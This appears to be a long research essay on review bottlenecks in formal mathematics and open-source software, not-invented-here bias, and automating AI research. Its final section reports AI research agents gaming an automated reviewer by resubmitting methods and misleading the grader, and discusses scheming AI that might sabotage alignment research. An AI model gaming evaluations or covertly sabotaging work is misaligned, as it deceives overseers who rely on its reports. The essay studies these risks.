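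More than 50 people contributed. The organizers posted tasks on a public board, and contributors claimed them by leaving a comment. Software ensured that only one person held each task at a time, and anyone who got stuck could give the task back. In an earlier project, Tao had tracked claims by hand. To submit a proof, a contributor opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project. Lean checked the proof automatically, and maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project, reviewed the request before accepting it.

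A small program called the kernel performs Lean's final check. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, axioms and results already in use, regardless of whether the author is a professor, an amateur or an AI system. The project also ran separate checking programs in case Lean itself had a fault. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and these versions are unlikely to share a bug.

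By April 14, 2025, the project had answered all 22 million questions. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Participants needed only a general familiarity with abstract algebra, and some had no graduate training in mathematics. But Tao had chosen the subject because it suited this approach. It had millions of separate questions, many of them easy, so someone could contribute without understanding the rest of the project. A single hard theorem might not divide into separate tasks as easily.

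### What Lean does not check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting natural numbers in Lean gives zero whenever the answer would otherwise be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they intended. A person has to read the definitions and the statement to catch the mistake.

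Lean also cannot determine whether a statement is worth proving. It did not check some of the project's other software, including the programs that worked out the remaining implications from the ones proved in Lean. An error in such a program could lead contributors to pursue false conjectures.

The project therefore still needed a lot of expert time. Bolan and colleagues compare its maintainers to the lead scientist and senior postdocs of a large experiment. The maintainers trained newcomers, created tasks, reviewed definitions, repaired the software and helped people who were stuck. At first there were too few maintainers to review everything properly. As a result, contributors developed a theory that already existed in mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and by the time they noticed, replacing their version was not worth the effort.

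### The review queue at mathlib

Mathlib shows the workload maintainers can face when people have to build on strangers' proofs for years. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the library had 1.9 million lines of code, about 30 maintainers and 1,500 open pull requests. That is about 50 pull requests per maintainer, although some were waiting for their authors to make changes. Most maintainers also had teaching, administrative or supervision duties.

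Reviewers ask whether a definition will be convenient for later work, whether a result is in the right place, and whether the proof will keep working when the library changes. They rarely need to look for mistakes in the logic. Review also teaches new contributors how to write for mathlib. To save maintainers' time, programs check the style and experienced contributors review some requests first. These contributors had approved about a third of the requests accepted into mathlib over the previous year.

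Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MathlibPR* that review was still slowing mathlib's growth in May 2026. They tested whether language models could help and found that the models struggled to distinguish pull requests that were ready to merge from those that passed the automatic checks but still needed changes or were never merged.

AI tools are also adding to the queue (thequantummilkman, *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*). In *sloplib*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Buzzard (2026) wrote that most maintainers seemed "kind of horrified" by the idea of letting AI write mathlib. He needs many results about elliptic curves for his project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought AI tools could probably supply them, but in poorly written code with proofs perhaps ten times as long as necessary. Mathlib contributors Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate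 library called "merely true" for such work. It would reduce the load on mathlib's reviewers, but anyone who built on its results might have to work with awkward definitions.

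## Review capacity in open-source software

Mathlib's reviewers can rely on Lean to check the logic of every proof. Most open-source projects have only tests, which show that a change works in the cases someone thought to test. A maintainer has to judge the rest by reading the code.

### From pull request to upkeep

Anyone can copy an open-source program, alter it and open a pull request, but only maintainers can merge the change into the project's code. Software usually builds the program and runs the tests first. A maintainer then considers whether the change solves a real problem, fits the design and will be easy to maintain. The contributor may have to revise it several times. After the merge, the project has to fix the new code's bugs and keep it working as the rest of the program changes, often without the contributor's help.

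Until recently, the effort of writing code limited how many changes a project received. If a change takes ten hours to write and one hour to review, ten people writing full-time keep one reviewer busy. If an AI tool writes the same change in five minutes, one person can keep twelve reviewers busy. The effort of writing code was also a rough test of quality, because a contributor had to know something about the project to produce a plausible change.

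Reviewing newcomers' work was also a way to recruit contributors. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) explains that he used to review newcomers' changes first at Apache DataFusion, a data-processing project he helps maintain, because the project needed people to write code and he considered teaching them an investment. Now the project receives far more code than it can review, and regular contributors often wait weeks for his review.

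### Why a small increase can cause long delays

Suppose a team can review c changes a week and a changes arrive. If they arrive at random and review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision:

average weeks = 1 / (c − a)

For a team that can review 10 changes a week, this gives:

| Changes arriving per week | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
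|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 12 | No stable average | Grows by 2 a week |

In the first four rows, the team has enough time to review every change. Delays still build up because reviewers cannot save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. A 19% increase in submissions, from 8 changes a week to 9.5, makes the average wait four times as long. At 12 a week, the backlog passes 100 within a year, and the team would need ten weeks without new submissions to clear it.

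The formula assumes that reviewers work at a constant speed. But they may hurry or skip checks when the queue is long, so overload can lower the quality of review instead of lengthening waits.

### Security reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have received large numbers of both good and bad submissions. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg estimates that curl has up to 30 billion installations, so the maintainers generally handle security reports before other work. The project used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for each security flaw found.

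In a talk summarized in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg said that about one in six security reports to curl used to describe a real flaw. Then people began asking AI tools to find flaws and submitting the answers without checking them. One report from May 2025 included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session, but the session was fake and the function it described did not exist in curl. By July 2025, only about 5% of reports were valid, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

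Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked only partly. The project ended the payments at the end of January 2026.

By April the bad reports had largely stopped, but the overload continued. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, and 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. Of the rest, a larger share than before identified ordinary bugs.

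To illustrate the effect on workload, suppose checking a report takes three hours and fixing a confirmed flaw takes another ten. These times are invented, but the report rates and the shares of reports confirmed are curl's.

| | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the same length of time | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed flaws | 5 | 31 |
| Hours spent checking | 300 | 600 |
| Hours spent fixing | 50 | 310 |
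| Total hours | 350 | 910 |
| Total hours per confirmed flaw | 70 | 29 |

The work per confirmed flaw falls by more than half, but the total work rises to 2.6 times its earlier level. Better reports may be quicker to check, but even if checking took half as long, the total would still be 610 hours. Good reports also create more work after checking than bad ones, because maintainers have to fix the flaws, and quickly, since attackers can use the same tools to find them. Stenberg expected the overload to get worse.

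It is unclear how much ending the payments helped. In early February, Stenberg said the first data suggested it might make little difference. AI tools were also improving, and people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

### How common the problem is

Afroz and colleagues looked for a similar change in ordinary pull requests. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025 across 294 popular projects on the software-hosting site GitHub. They then fitted a statistical model to the first two years to estimate what would have happened in 2025 without a surge of AI-written contributions.

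| Contributors | Pull requests per week, compared with the estimate | Share merged, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 520 more (+6.8%) | −1.1% |
| Those who contributed more than once | 497 more (+6.9%) | −3.5% |
| Those who contributed once | 25 more (+5.8%) | −18.2% |

The last figure is a relative change. Maintainers merged roughly 41% of one-time contributors' pull requests instead of the expected 50%, an absolute difference of about nine percentage points. But one-time contributors submitted only about 5% of the extra pull requests. Most of the added review work came from repeat contributors' pull requests.

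A 6.8% increase would take the team in the earlier example from 9 changes a week to about 9.6, and lengthen the average wait from one week to more than two and a half. The same increase would have little effect on a team with plenty of spare time.

The study has no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI and no way to identify which pull requests AI wrote, so other changes in 2025 could account for part of the estimated effect. When Afroz and colleagues tested a false start date of January 2024 for the surge, they found no effect on pull requests, which is reassuring. They did find one on issues, the bug reports and requests that people post to a project, so their results for issues are weaker. The merge-rate estimates are also hard to reconcile. The overall rate fell less than the rate in either group, although every pull request belongs to one of the two groups and both grew at similar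 rates.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) relied on maintainers' judgment to identify "slop," a common insult for low-quality AI output. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with that word or a similar one in the title or label, then removed false matches by hand. This left 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects. There were at most five a month through mid-2025, 62 in January 2026, and between 327 and 342 a month from May to July.

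Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 labeled changes, compared with about 85% in an older sample from before AI coding tools. This is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers used the label for changes they didn't want. The typical labeled change was no larger than the typical change in the older sample, and half of the rejected labeled changes were closed within about six hours. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases.

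Two projects accounted for 42% of the flagged pull requests, and most of the 76 projects had fewer than five. Many maintainers close bad changes without using the word, so the true number is probably much higher. Some of the growth may reflect the word becoming popular.

A Linux Foundation survey (Boysel et al.) suggests that the problem is much more widespread. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter 2026), a summary written for the foundation, reports that respondents estimated 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output, or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Of the maintainers of those larger projects, 64% said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.

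These figures are people's impressions rather than counts. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* reports 234 respondents, including both contributors and maintainers, so the figures for large projects come from a smaller group. The Linux Foundation recruited at least some respondents through an open invitation, *survey on generative ai and open source software development*, which may have attracted people with strong views on the subject.

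The three sets of figures cover different periods. If a quarter of all pull requests are unwanted AI output and the others have not decreased, the total must have risen by at least a third. Afroz and colleagues found no increase that large, but their data stop in December 2025, just before the steepest rise in the counts by Raskin and colleagues.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper compares developers with colleagues in the same months and attributes a smaller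 increase, about 1.5-fold, to AI.

The company still merged 85% of pull requests, down slightly from 91%, and the share that undid an earlier change did not rise. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

But people reviewed much less of the code. The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. He and colleagues' percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period:

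| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The company's human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without human review grew ninefold. The share of pull requests covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%, and the company let software approve some automatically. In open-source AI research projects, too, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code.

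The stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the company was changing how it decided what to merge. The steady rate of undone changes is more informative, but it could miss minor bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

The company also had several advantages over a volunteer project. The people writing its code were employees working on what the company wanted, and a reviewer could expect them to be there next month to fix a mistake. Many of them could also review code, so the number of reviewers could grow along with the number of changes. The company paid for AI tools without a spending limit, and monthly spending on the main one rose from $42 per developer to $856 in nine months. Managers could decide that some changes no longer needed human review.

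Stenberg says the median open-source project, by contrast, has one maintainer, often working in their spare time. The contributors may be strangers who want a line on a résumé, and the maintainer has no authority over them. Even with its advantages, the company kept up mainly by reviewing less. Doing so is riskier for a program like curl, which has billions of installations run by other people.

Some companies want to end human code review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents that humans must not review code. Others in the debate insist that a person remain responsible at every step.

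### Ways to limit submissions

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how they were responding, then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each response. The table shows seven of the eleven responses, with the effort ratings that Afroz and colleagues based on the interviews. The last column is an inference from how each response works.

| Response | Likely to adopt | Effort | Effect on newcomers |
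|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests | 73% | Low | Quick feedback, but little help with a failed test |
| Closing changes with obvious warning signs | 71% | Low | Some honest beginners get no review |
| Asking contributors to explain their changes | 67% | Medium | More work, but a chance to show understanding |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low | Very little burden |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High | Faster comments, less contact with maintainers |
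| Verified identity or a member's endorsement | 39% | High | Hard to join without knowing someone |
| Sharing the sorting of submissions among more people | 34% | High | A way to learn how to review |

Only the last response adds human reviewers, and it had the least support, which is understandable because someone has to find and train them. Most of the others are meant to reduce the number of changes that reach a maintainer. Waiting time rises steeply near full capacity, so removing even a few changes can shorten it considerably. If a filter stops 3 of the 12 changes that arrive each week in the earlier example, the backlog stops growing and the average wait settles at one week.

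**Submission limits** do little harm to newcomers, who seldom need several pull requests open at once. GitHub began letting projects set these limits in June 2026, and DataFusion introduced them after contributors submitted more than ten pull requests in a day. However, they would not stop most unwanted changes. Raskin and colleagues' figures imply that about two thirds of the flagged pull requests were the author's first flagged one in that project.

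Disclosure rules save little time by themselves, because maintainers still have to read the change and people can lie, as they did at curl. Only 14% of the authors in Raskin and colleagues' sample said at the start that they had used AI. But a rule gives maintainers a simple reason to close a change if they discover its author hid the use of AI.

Asking for an explanation comes closer to testing what maintainers care about. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes outright, but they wanted a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility. When judging newcomers, they gave more weight to how the person took part in the review than to reputation alone. But AI can write the answers too. Lamb often gets what look like unedited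 AI replies within minutes, and reading them takes up the time he was trying to save.

Lamb now plans to put users of the software and known contributors first. Suppose 9.5 changes a week arrive at the team that can review 10, with 5 from regulars and 4.5 from newcomers. If reviewers put a newcomer's change aside whenever a regular's arrives, regulars wait 0.2 weeks on average and newcomers wait four weeks. The average wait across all changes is still two weeks, so the rule saves no reviewing time unless maintainers also stop reviewing some of the newcomers' changes. Lamb admits that the rule makes it harder for newcomers to build a track record, since they now need one to get reviews, but he expects motivated people to find a way to do it.

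AI reviewers can save more time, and Carter reports that 77% of maintainers already use AI tools to summarize changes or look for bugs. But language models did poorly in Xie and colleagues' test on mathlib, and an AI reviewer may miss mistakes that a similar model made when writing the code. Newcomers who deal mainly with AI reviewers also have less chance to get to know the maintainers. According to Carter, 46% of maintainers think AI has increased newcomers' need for mentoring and 22% think it has reduced it. ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」 疲弊するメンテナンス現場に生じた“摩擦* gives the second figure as 32%, but in both versions more maintainers see an increase than a reduction.

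Closing the project to outsiders saves the most time immediately and loses little code. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors to popular projects but wrote less than 2% of the changes. The larger loss comes later, because some of those people would have become maintainers.

Suppose a project has ten maintainers who each review one change a week, and twelve changes arrive each week. Closing the project to outsiders cuts arrivals to seven a week, and the average wait falls to a third of a week. But if one maintainer leaves each year and nobody replaces them, after three years the remaining seven can review only as many changes as arrive, and the backlog starts to build again. Afroz and colleagues warn of this kind of decline but could not test for it, because their data end before February 2026, when GitHub began letting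 projects turn off pull requests completely.

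## Why organizations reject research done elsewhere

Open-source projects lose good changes from outsiders when their maintainers have no time to review them, but other organizations reject good outside work even when they have time. The VDMA, an association of more than 3,100 German engineering companies, asked outsiders for help with six technical problems that its members had not solved, and received nearly 20 proposals for each. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) reports that many of the proposals were feasible, but the members adopted none. Their developers insisted on working out their own solutions.

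### Bias or good judgment?

Not-invented-here behavior means undervaluing or rejecting knowledge because it came from outside the group. *Opening the black box of "not invented here"* (Antons and Piller, 2015) defines the attitude behind it as a negative view of knowledge from another field, organization or part of the world. Someone with this attitude tends to reject outside work regardless of its value.

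People also have good reasons to reject outside work. It may be wrong, it may not fit their equipment, somebody else may own the patent, or adapting it may cost more than it is worth.

Rejection is biased if the same people would have accepted the same work from a colleague. A low adoption rate cannot show this. The VDMA's experience looks like bias, but it does not show whether the developers would have accepted identical proposals from their own colleagues.

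### Fifty project groups in one company

Engineers had long believed that a group whose members stay together for years comes to think it has a monopoly on knowledge in its specialty. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) looked for signs of this in 50 project groups at a large American corporation's research facility. The facility's 345 professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work on one random day a week for 15 weeks. Seven department managers and two laboratory directors used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew.

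| Average time members had been on the project | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Katz and Allen fitted a curve to these ratings, after smoothing them with a moving average:

rating = 4.89 × T^0.27 × e^(−0.10T)

T is the average number of years team members have spent on the project. The first factor, T^0.27, rises as people learn to work together. The second, e^(−0.10T), falls by almost 10% a year. Their product peaks at 0.27 / 0.10 = 2.7 years. Katz and Allen suggested that not-invented-here behavior might explain the second factor, but anything that harms a project a little more each year would produce the same curve.

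Among the 30 groups whose members had worked together for an average of at least 2.5 years, those together longer also talked less to professionals outside the company. They talked less among themselves too, although Katz and Allen had expected a closed group to become more tightly knit. *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), the published version of the study, attributes the decline in performance mainly to these drops in communication.

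Katz and Allen did not measure attitudes to outside work, so their study cannot show that attitude was the cause. Managers may have left weaker engineers on old projects, or the projects may have run out of interesting problems, leaving people less to talk about. Katz and Allen could rule out age more convincingly, because among groups of similar age, those with more time on the project still had lower ratings.

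Katz and Allen's own figures also don't fit the simplest version of the theory well. In the 12 development groups that had been together longest, the correlation between time on the project and performance was −0.39. It shrank to −0.20 after Katz and Allen allowed for how much each group talked to other divisions, such as marketing and manufacturing, but allowing for contact with outside professionals made no such difference. These groups may have suffered more from losing touch with their own company than from ignoring outside science, though the figures are rough because there were only 12 groups.

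### Fourteen problems at NASA

A later study, *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA* (Lifshitz-Assaf, 2018), followed individual scientists as they decided what to do with outside solutions. Lifshitz-Assaf spent three years with the NASA directorate that studies human health in space, collected data on 98 scientists, engineers and other professionals, and conducted 104 interviews.

In 2009 the directorate posted 14 of its most important research problems on three websites where anyone could propose a solution, and offered prizes of $15,000 to $30,000. Meanwhile, about 100 NASA professionals kept working on the same problems with their usual partners. More than 3,000 people from 80 countries took up the problems online and submitted over 300 solutions. NASA's staff judged that these fully solved three problems and partly solved six. The usual methods produced no major advance in the same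 period, but a NASA project normally took three to five years, so the comparison favored the websites.

The most celebrated solution predicted solar storms, which can endanger astronauts and damage satellites. Existing methods gave one or two hours' warning with 50% accuracy. A semiretired radio engineer in New Hampshire used data from ground-based radio equipment instead of satellites and could give eight hours' warning with 75% accuracy. NASA's specialists tested his method and found it 80 to 85% accurate. These percentages do not measure how many false alarms the method gave, which matters for a rare event.

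The directorate's managers then proposed using the websites routinely, and the staff split.

| Response | Share of staff | What they did with outside solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the whole research process | 13% | Used them, and ran new projects in public |
| Opened parts of it | 30% | Tested and used them alongside their own work |
| Pretended to take part | 22% | Put them aside |
| Refused openly | 11% | Rejected them without testing |
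| Had little to do with it | 24% | – |

The third group was easy to mistake for the second because its members praised the idea and posted problems. An organization that measured adoption by counting posted problems would have classed them as adopters. But they chose unimportant problems and never tested the answers. One lead scientist could not remember where he had put a solution. In another laboratory, the staff did not know their own leaders were taking part.

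The people at NASA who did use outside solutions came to see their jobs differently. Scientists there had thought of themselves as problem solvers, and some wore T-shirts that read "I am an innovator". During an argument about the websites, a respected lead scientist told her colleagues that they were responsible for finding solutions, wherever they came from. "You are the solution seeker!" she said, and many of them adopted the phrase.

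Their daily work also changed. Some began a project by looking for a solution outside the organization and started internal development only if they found nothing. They learned to describe a problem so that strangers could understand it, and to test an outsider's answer as strictly as a colleague's. One lead scientist described her new role as combining results from many sources instead of working on every part of the research. In 2012, astronauts on the space station urgently needed a medical device. An engineer spent a weekend searching online and found a doctor who had built one in his garage, and her colleagues retold the story with her as the hero.

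### Identity, knowledge, cost and incentives

Lifshitz-Assaf concludes that a threat to scientists' identity explains the split. Scientists who objected often talked about why they had joined NASA. One called the idea "a slap in the face", and another said that asking outsiders to solve a problem felt like cheating. According to Hannen and colleagues' summary, Antons and Piller's review also lists protecting one's self-image as one of five purposes the attitude can serve. The other four are protecting a group's standing, expressing one's values, avoiding having to rethink one's beliefs, and securing the rewards of having one's own ideas.

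The NASA evidence that identity affects adoption is good but not conclusive. Lifshitz-Assaf found that the new identity and the new working methods reinforced each other, so people may have started calling themselves solution seekers partly because they were already using outside solutions. She also found that people who had moved between projects and disciplines were more likely to adopt outside solutions, perhaps because they were less attached to one way of working or better at understanding unfamiliar work.

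A different explanation is **lack of knowledge**, which can make rejection reasonable. Suppose a company receives ten outside proposals, one of which would work and be worth $500,000. Testing each proposal costs $60,000. If nobody at the company can tell the proposals apart, it would have to spend $600,000 on testing to gain $500,000, so it should reject them all. A second company has a specialist who can read a proposal for $2,000 and recognize seven of the nine bad ones. It spends $20,000 on reading and $180,000 on testing the other three, and comes out $300,000 ahead.

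Both companies are acting sensibly. As Cohen and Levinthal argue, a company can rationally reject outside research because it underinvested earlier, as happens in lockout. If the first company's managers followed advice to be more open-minded, they would only lose money.

Some evidence suggests that an organization's existing knowledge affects how it responds to outside research. In a study of small and medium-sized Danish firms by Burcharth and Fosfuri, cited by Hannen and colleagues, training that gave newcomers a strong company identity also made them more negative about outside knowledge, especially in firms whose own knowledge was less specialized. But lack of knowledge does not explain the split at NASA, where people who disagreed often had similar training and worked in the same laboratory.

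**The difficulty of adapting** outside work was the reason NASA's scientists gave most often when managers met them individually. The managers quickly solved the legal, technical and purchasing problems the scientists raised, but the resistance continued. Elsewhere, this difficulty is probably decisive. For example, an AI-written proof offered to mathlib can be correct and still require too much work from the maintainers.

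The effect of rewarding people for their own inventions is harder to test. NASA did not change its rewards during the study, and different units faced similar pressures, so incentives cannot easily explain why colleagues reacted differently. Incentives could still have made everyone less willing to use outside work.

### When managers prefer outsiders' ideas

Incentives can also make outside knowledge more attractive. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) examines two American companies where managers seemed to value outsiders' ideas more than their colleagues'. One of them, the restaurant chain Fresh Choice, admired a small competitor called Zoopa and copied its food, design and training materials. In 1997 Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, partly for its ideas. Fresh Choice's managers then lost interest in those ideas and concentrated on cutting Zoopa's costs. All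 three Zoopa general managers who had joined Fresh Choice left within three months of the purchase.

From the mid-1990s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory developed an online service for printing, summarizing and translating documents. Xerox had stopped funding its own service by 1999, but when a start-up called Impresse offered something similar, the company sent two managers to consider a partnership or even a purchase.

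Menon and Pfeffer give two reasons. A manager who praises a colleague's idea helps a rival for promotion, while one who learns from a competitor gets credit for watching the market. Managers also see the flaws in their colleagues' work up close but mostly see outsiders' work in its finished form. Both cases have other possible explanations. Impresse's existence was new evidence that customers might want the service, so Xerox's managers had better reason to be interested than three years earlier.

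Menon and Pfeffer also surveyed 42 experienced managers, who rated learning from outsiders at 4.3 out of 5 and learning from colleagues at 3.9. However, "outsiders" included customers, and the managers were not judging the same idea from two sources, so experiments are more convincing on this point. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) found that people expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's knowledge, and valued it less as a result. They wanted an external rival's knowledge more when that rival was more threatening. A Chicago Booth Review article about this research, published under the same title, notes that a company can pay consultants for something its own staff already know.

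Hussinger and Wastyn (2016), in *In search for the not‐invented‐here syndrome*, found more internal resistance to knowledge from similar organizations, such as competitors. This need not contradict a preference for outside ideas over colleagues' ideas, because the study compared outside sources with each other. Employees may resist a competitor's ideas more than a university's and still prefer them to a colleague's.

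### Work done by machines

Experiments on machine advice have also found bias in both directions. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

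Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people the same numerical advice under different labels, and people followed it more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because most people in these experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake.

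People can also rely on a machine too much. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave business consultants a problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Current models would make different mistakes, but users who cannot tell which answers are wrong can still be misled.

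The people who reported made-up security flaws to curl in 2025 relied on AI tools in the same way. The 2025 and 2026 studies of code review described earlier provide less evidence about bias against machines. None of them gave reviewers the same code under different labels, so their results can't distinguish this bias from reviewers' judgments of the code's quality.

Where work comes from can also be useful evidence of its quality. In 2025, hardly any of the security reports sent to curl were valid, so a maintainer had good reason to be suspicious of one that looked AI-written. After the reports improved in 2026, a maintainer who remained as suspicious would have dismissed more real flaws.

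### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Few of the many suggestions for reducing not-invented-here behavior have been tested. Hannen and colleagues counted fewer than five peer-reviewed studies of remedies before their own. These examined an open climate in innovation units, employee training, and introducing newcomers with less emphasis on the company's superiority. *What do we have in-common* (2021), which presented a short exercise to help employees see outsiders as part of a common group, still described the evidence as scarce.

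Hannen and colleagues surveyed 565 research projects to see whether perspective taking, or considering a matter from the other party's point of view, could limit the effect of a negative attitude to outside knowledge without changing the attitude. Professionals who had the attitude but practiced perspective taking absorbed about as much outside knowledge as those without the attitude. But people who consider others' views may differ in other ways, so the survey cannot show that teaching perspective taking would have the same effect.

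Katz and Allen's data support changing a group's membership gradually. Projects did best when their members' tenure varied moderately, with a standard deviation of about three years, and worse when it varied much more or less. This is also only a correlation, and replacing people requires the training effort described earlier.

Experiments support two remedies. Menon and colleagues found that people avoided an internal rival's knowledge less after a chance to affirm their own worth. In a 2018 follow-up on algorithms, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Both experiments measured immediate choices, but a research group may have to rely on an outside result for years.

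None of these remedies would help a group that lacks the knowledge to judge outside work. Such a group first needs people who understand the field. If it became more open to outside research without them, it might accept bad work as readily as good.

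## How AI research labor differs from past surges

A laboratory can copy an AI system but not a chemist, a codebreaker or an engineer. This difference makes some historical precedents less relevant and others more relevant.

### Training and numbers

At Bletchley Park and in Brooks's software projects, newcomers took up experienced people's time. Copies of a model all start with the same abilities, so a laboratory doesn't have to train each one. But they lack information about the laboratory until someone supplies it. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its remaining difficulties with automation on insufficient context and tools.

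Supplying context to AI systems takes roughly the same amount of work however many copies run. In the earlier example, a laboratory lost eight units of work in the first month to training 20 newcomers. If two veterans instead spend a month writing guides and setting up tools for an AI system, the laboratory loses two units, whether it then runs 20 copies or 2,000.

A laboratory with enough computing power can also start 1,000 copies of an AI researcher in the morning and stop them in the evening. The doubling of the NIH budget is a weaker precedent here, because copies don't need jobs when funding stops growing. Goolsbee's finding that sudden research spending raises scientists' pay also matters less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the cost of running one of its AI researchers at about $4 an hour, not counting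 the computing for its experiments, and reports paying human researchers $150 an hour.

Dierickx and Cool's argument about crash programs still applies when an experiment takes a fixed amount of time. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes. But some alignment failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, and running more copies of an AI researcher would not make an experiment of that length finish sooner.

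### Shared errors and unintended aims

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so using five of them protects less against failure than OSRD's five routes to the atomic bomb did, and a majority vote among them is less informative than one among Galaxy Zoo's volunteers. The table-making offices are a better precedent, because people there who used the same technique made the same mistakes.

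*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes ten hypothetical studies that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent studies. AI agents may share such a mistake because they have the same training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

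Chen and colleagues' agents tended to think alike. When the agents tried to reduce sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. The researchers attribute this to the dominant literature, which human researchers read too, so copying may not be the only cause.

The historical cases offer little guidance on workers who secretly pursue a different goal. Bletchley's secrecy rules limited what a disloyal employee could reveal but were not designed to catch false results. An AI system that schemes, meaning it covertly pursues its own aims, might sabotage research or hold back good work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that it might do so only in some fields. If so, its good work in chemistry would be no reason to trust its work on alignment.

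AI research agents already cheat in ordinary ways. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. The true number could be higher, since another AI system checked for cheating and may have missed some.

### Coordination and what remains afterward

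AI systems can also do some of the work that limited earlier surges. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, four agents surveyed the literature, five proposed and tested methods and shared their results on a forum, and other copies reviewed the code. On sycophancy, the five agents achieved 23% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17% without it, based on a single run of each setup. Apollo's review boards and open-source maintainers are weaker precedents if software can take over much of their job.

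When a surge in human research labor ends, some of the workers keep what they learned. Veterans of the Mathematical Tables Project later produced a standard handbook, and patenting later rose in places that did OSRD research. Copies of an AI model leave behind no such group of experienced workers. This loss could matter less than the breakup of Apollo's engineering teams, because a newer model may be more capable anyway. But if the people supervising the copies have not learned the work themselves, they may be less able to judge what the newer model does.

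### What counts as success

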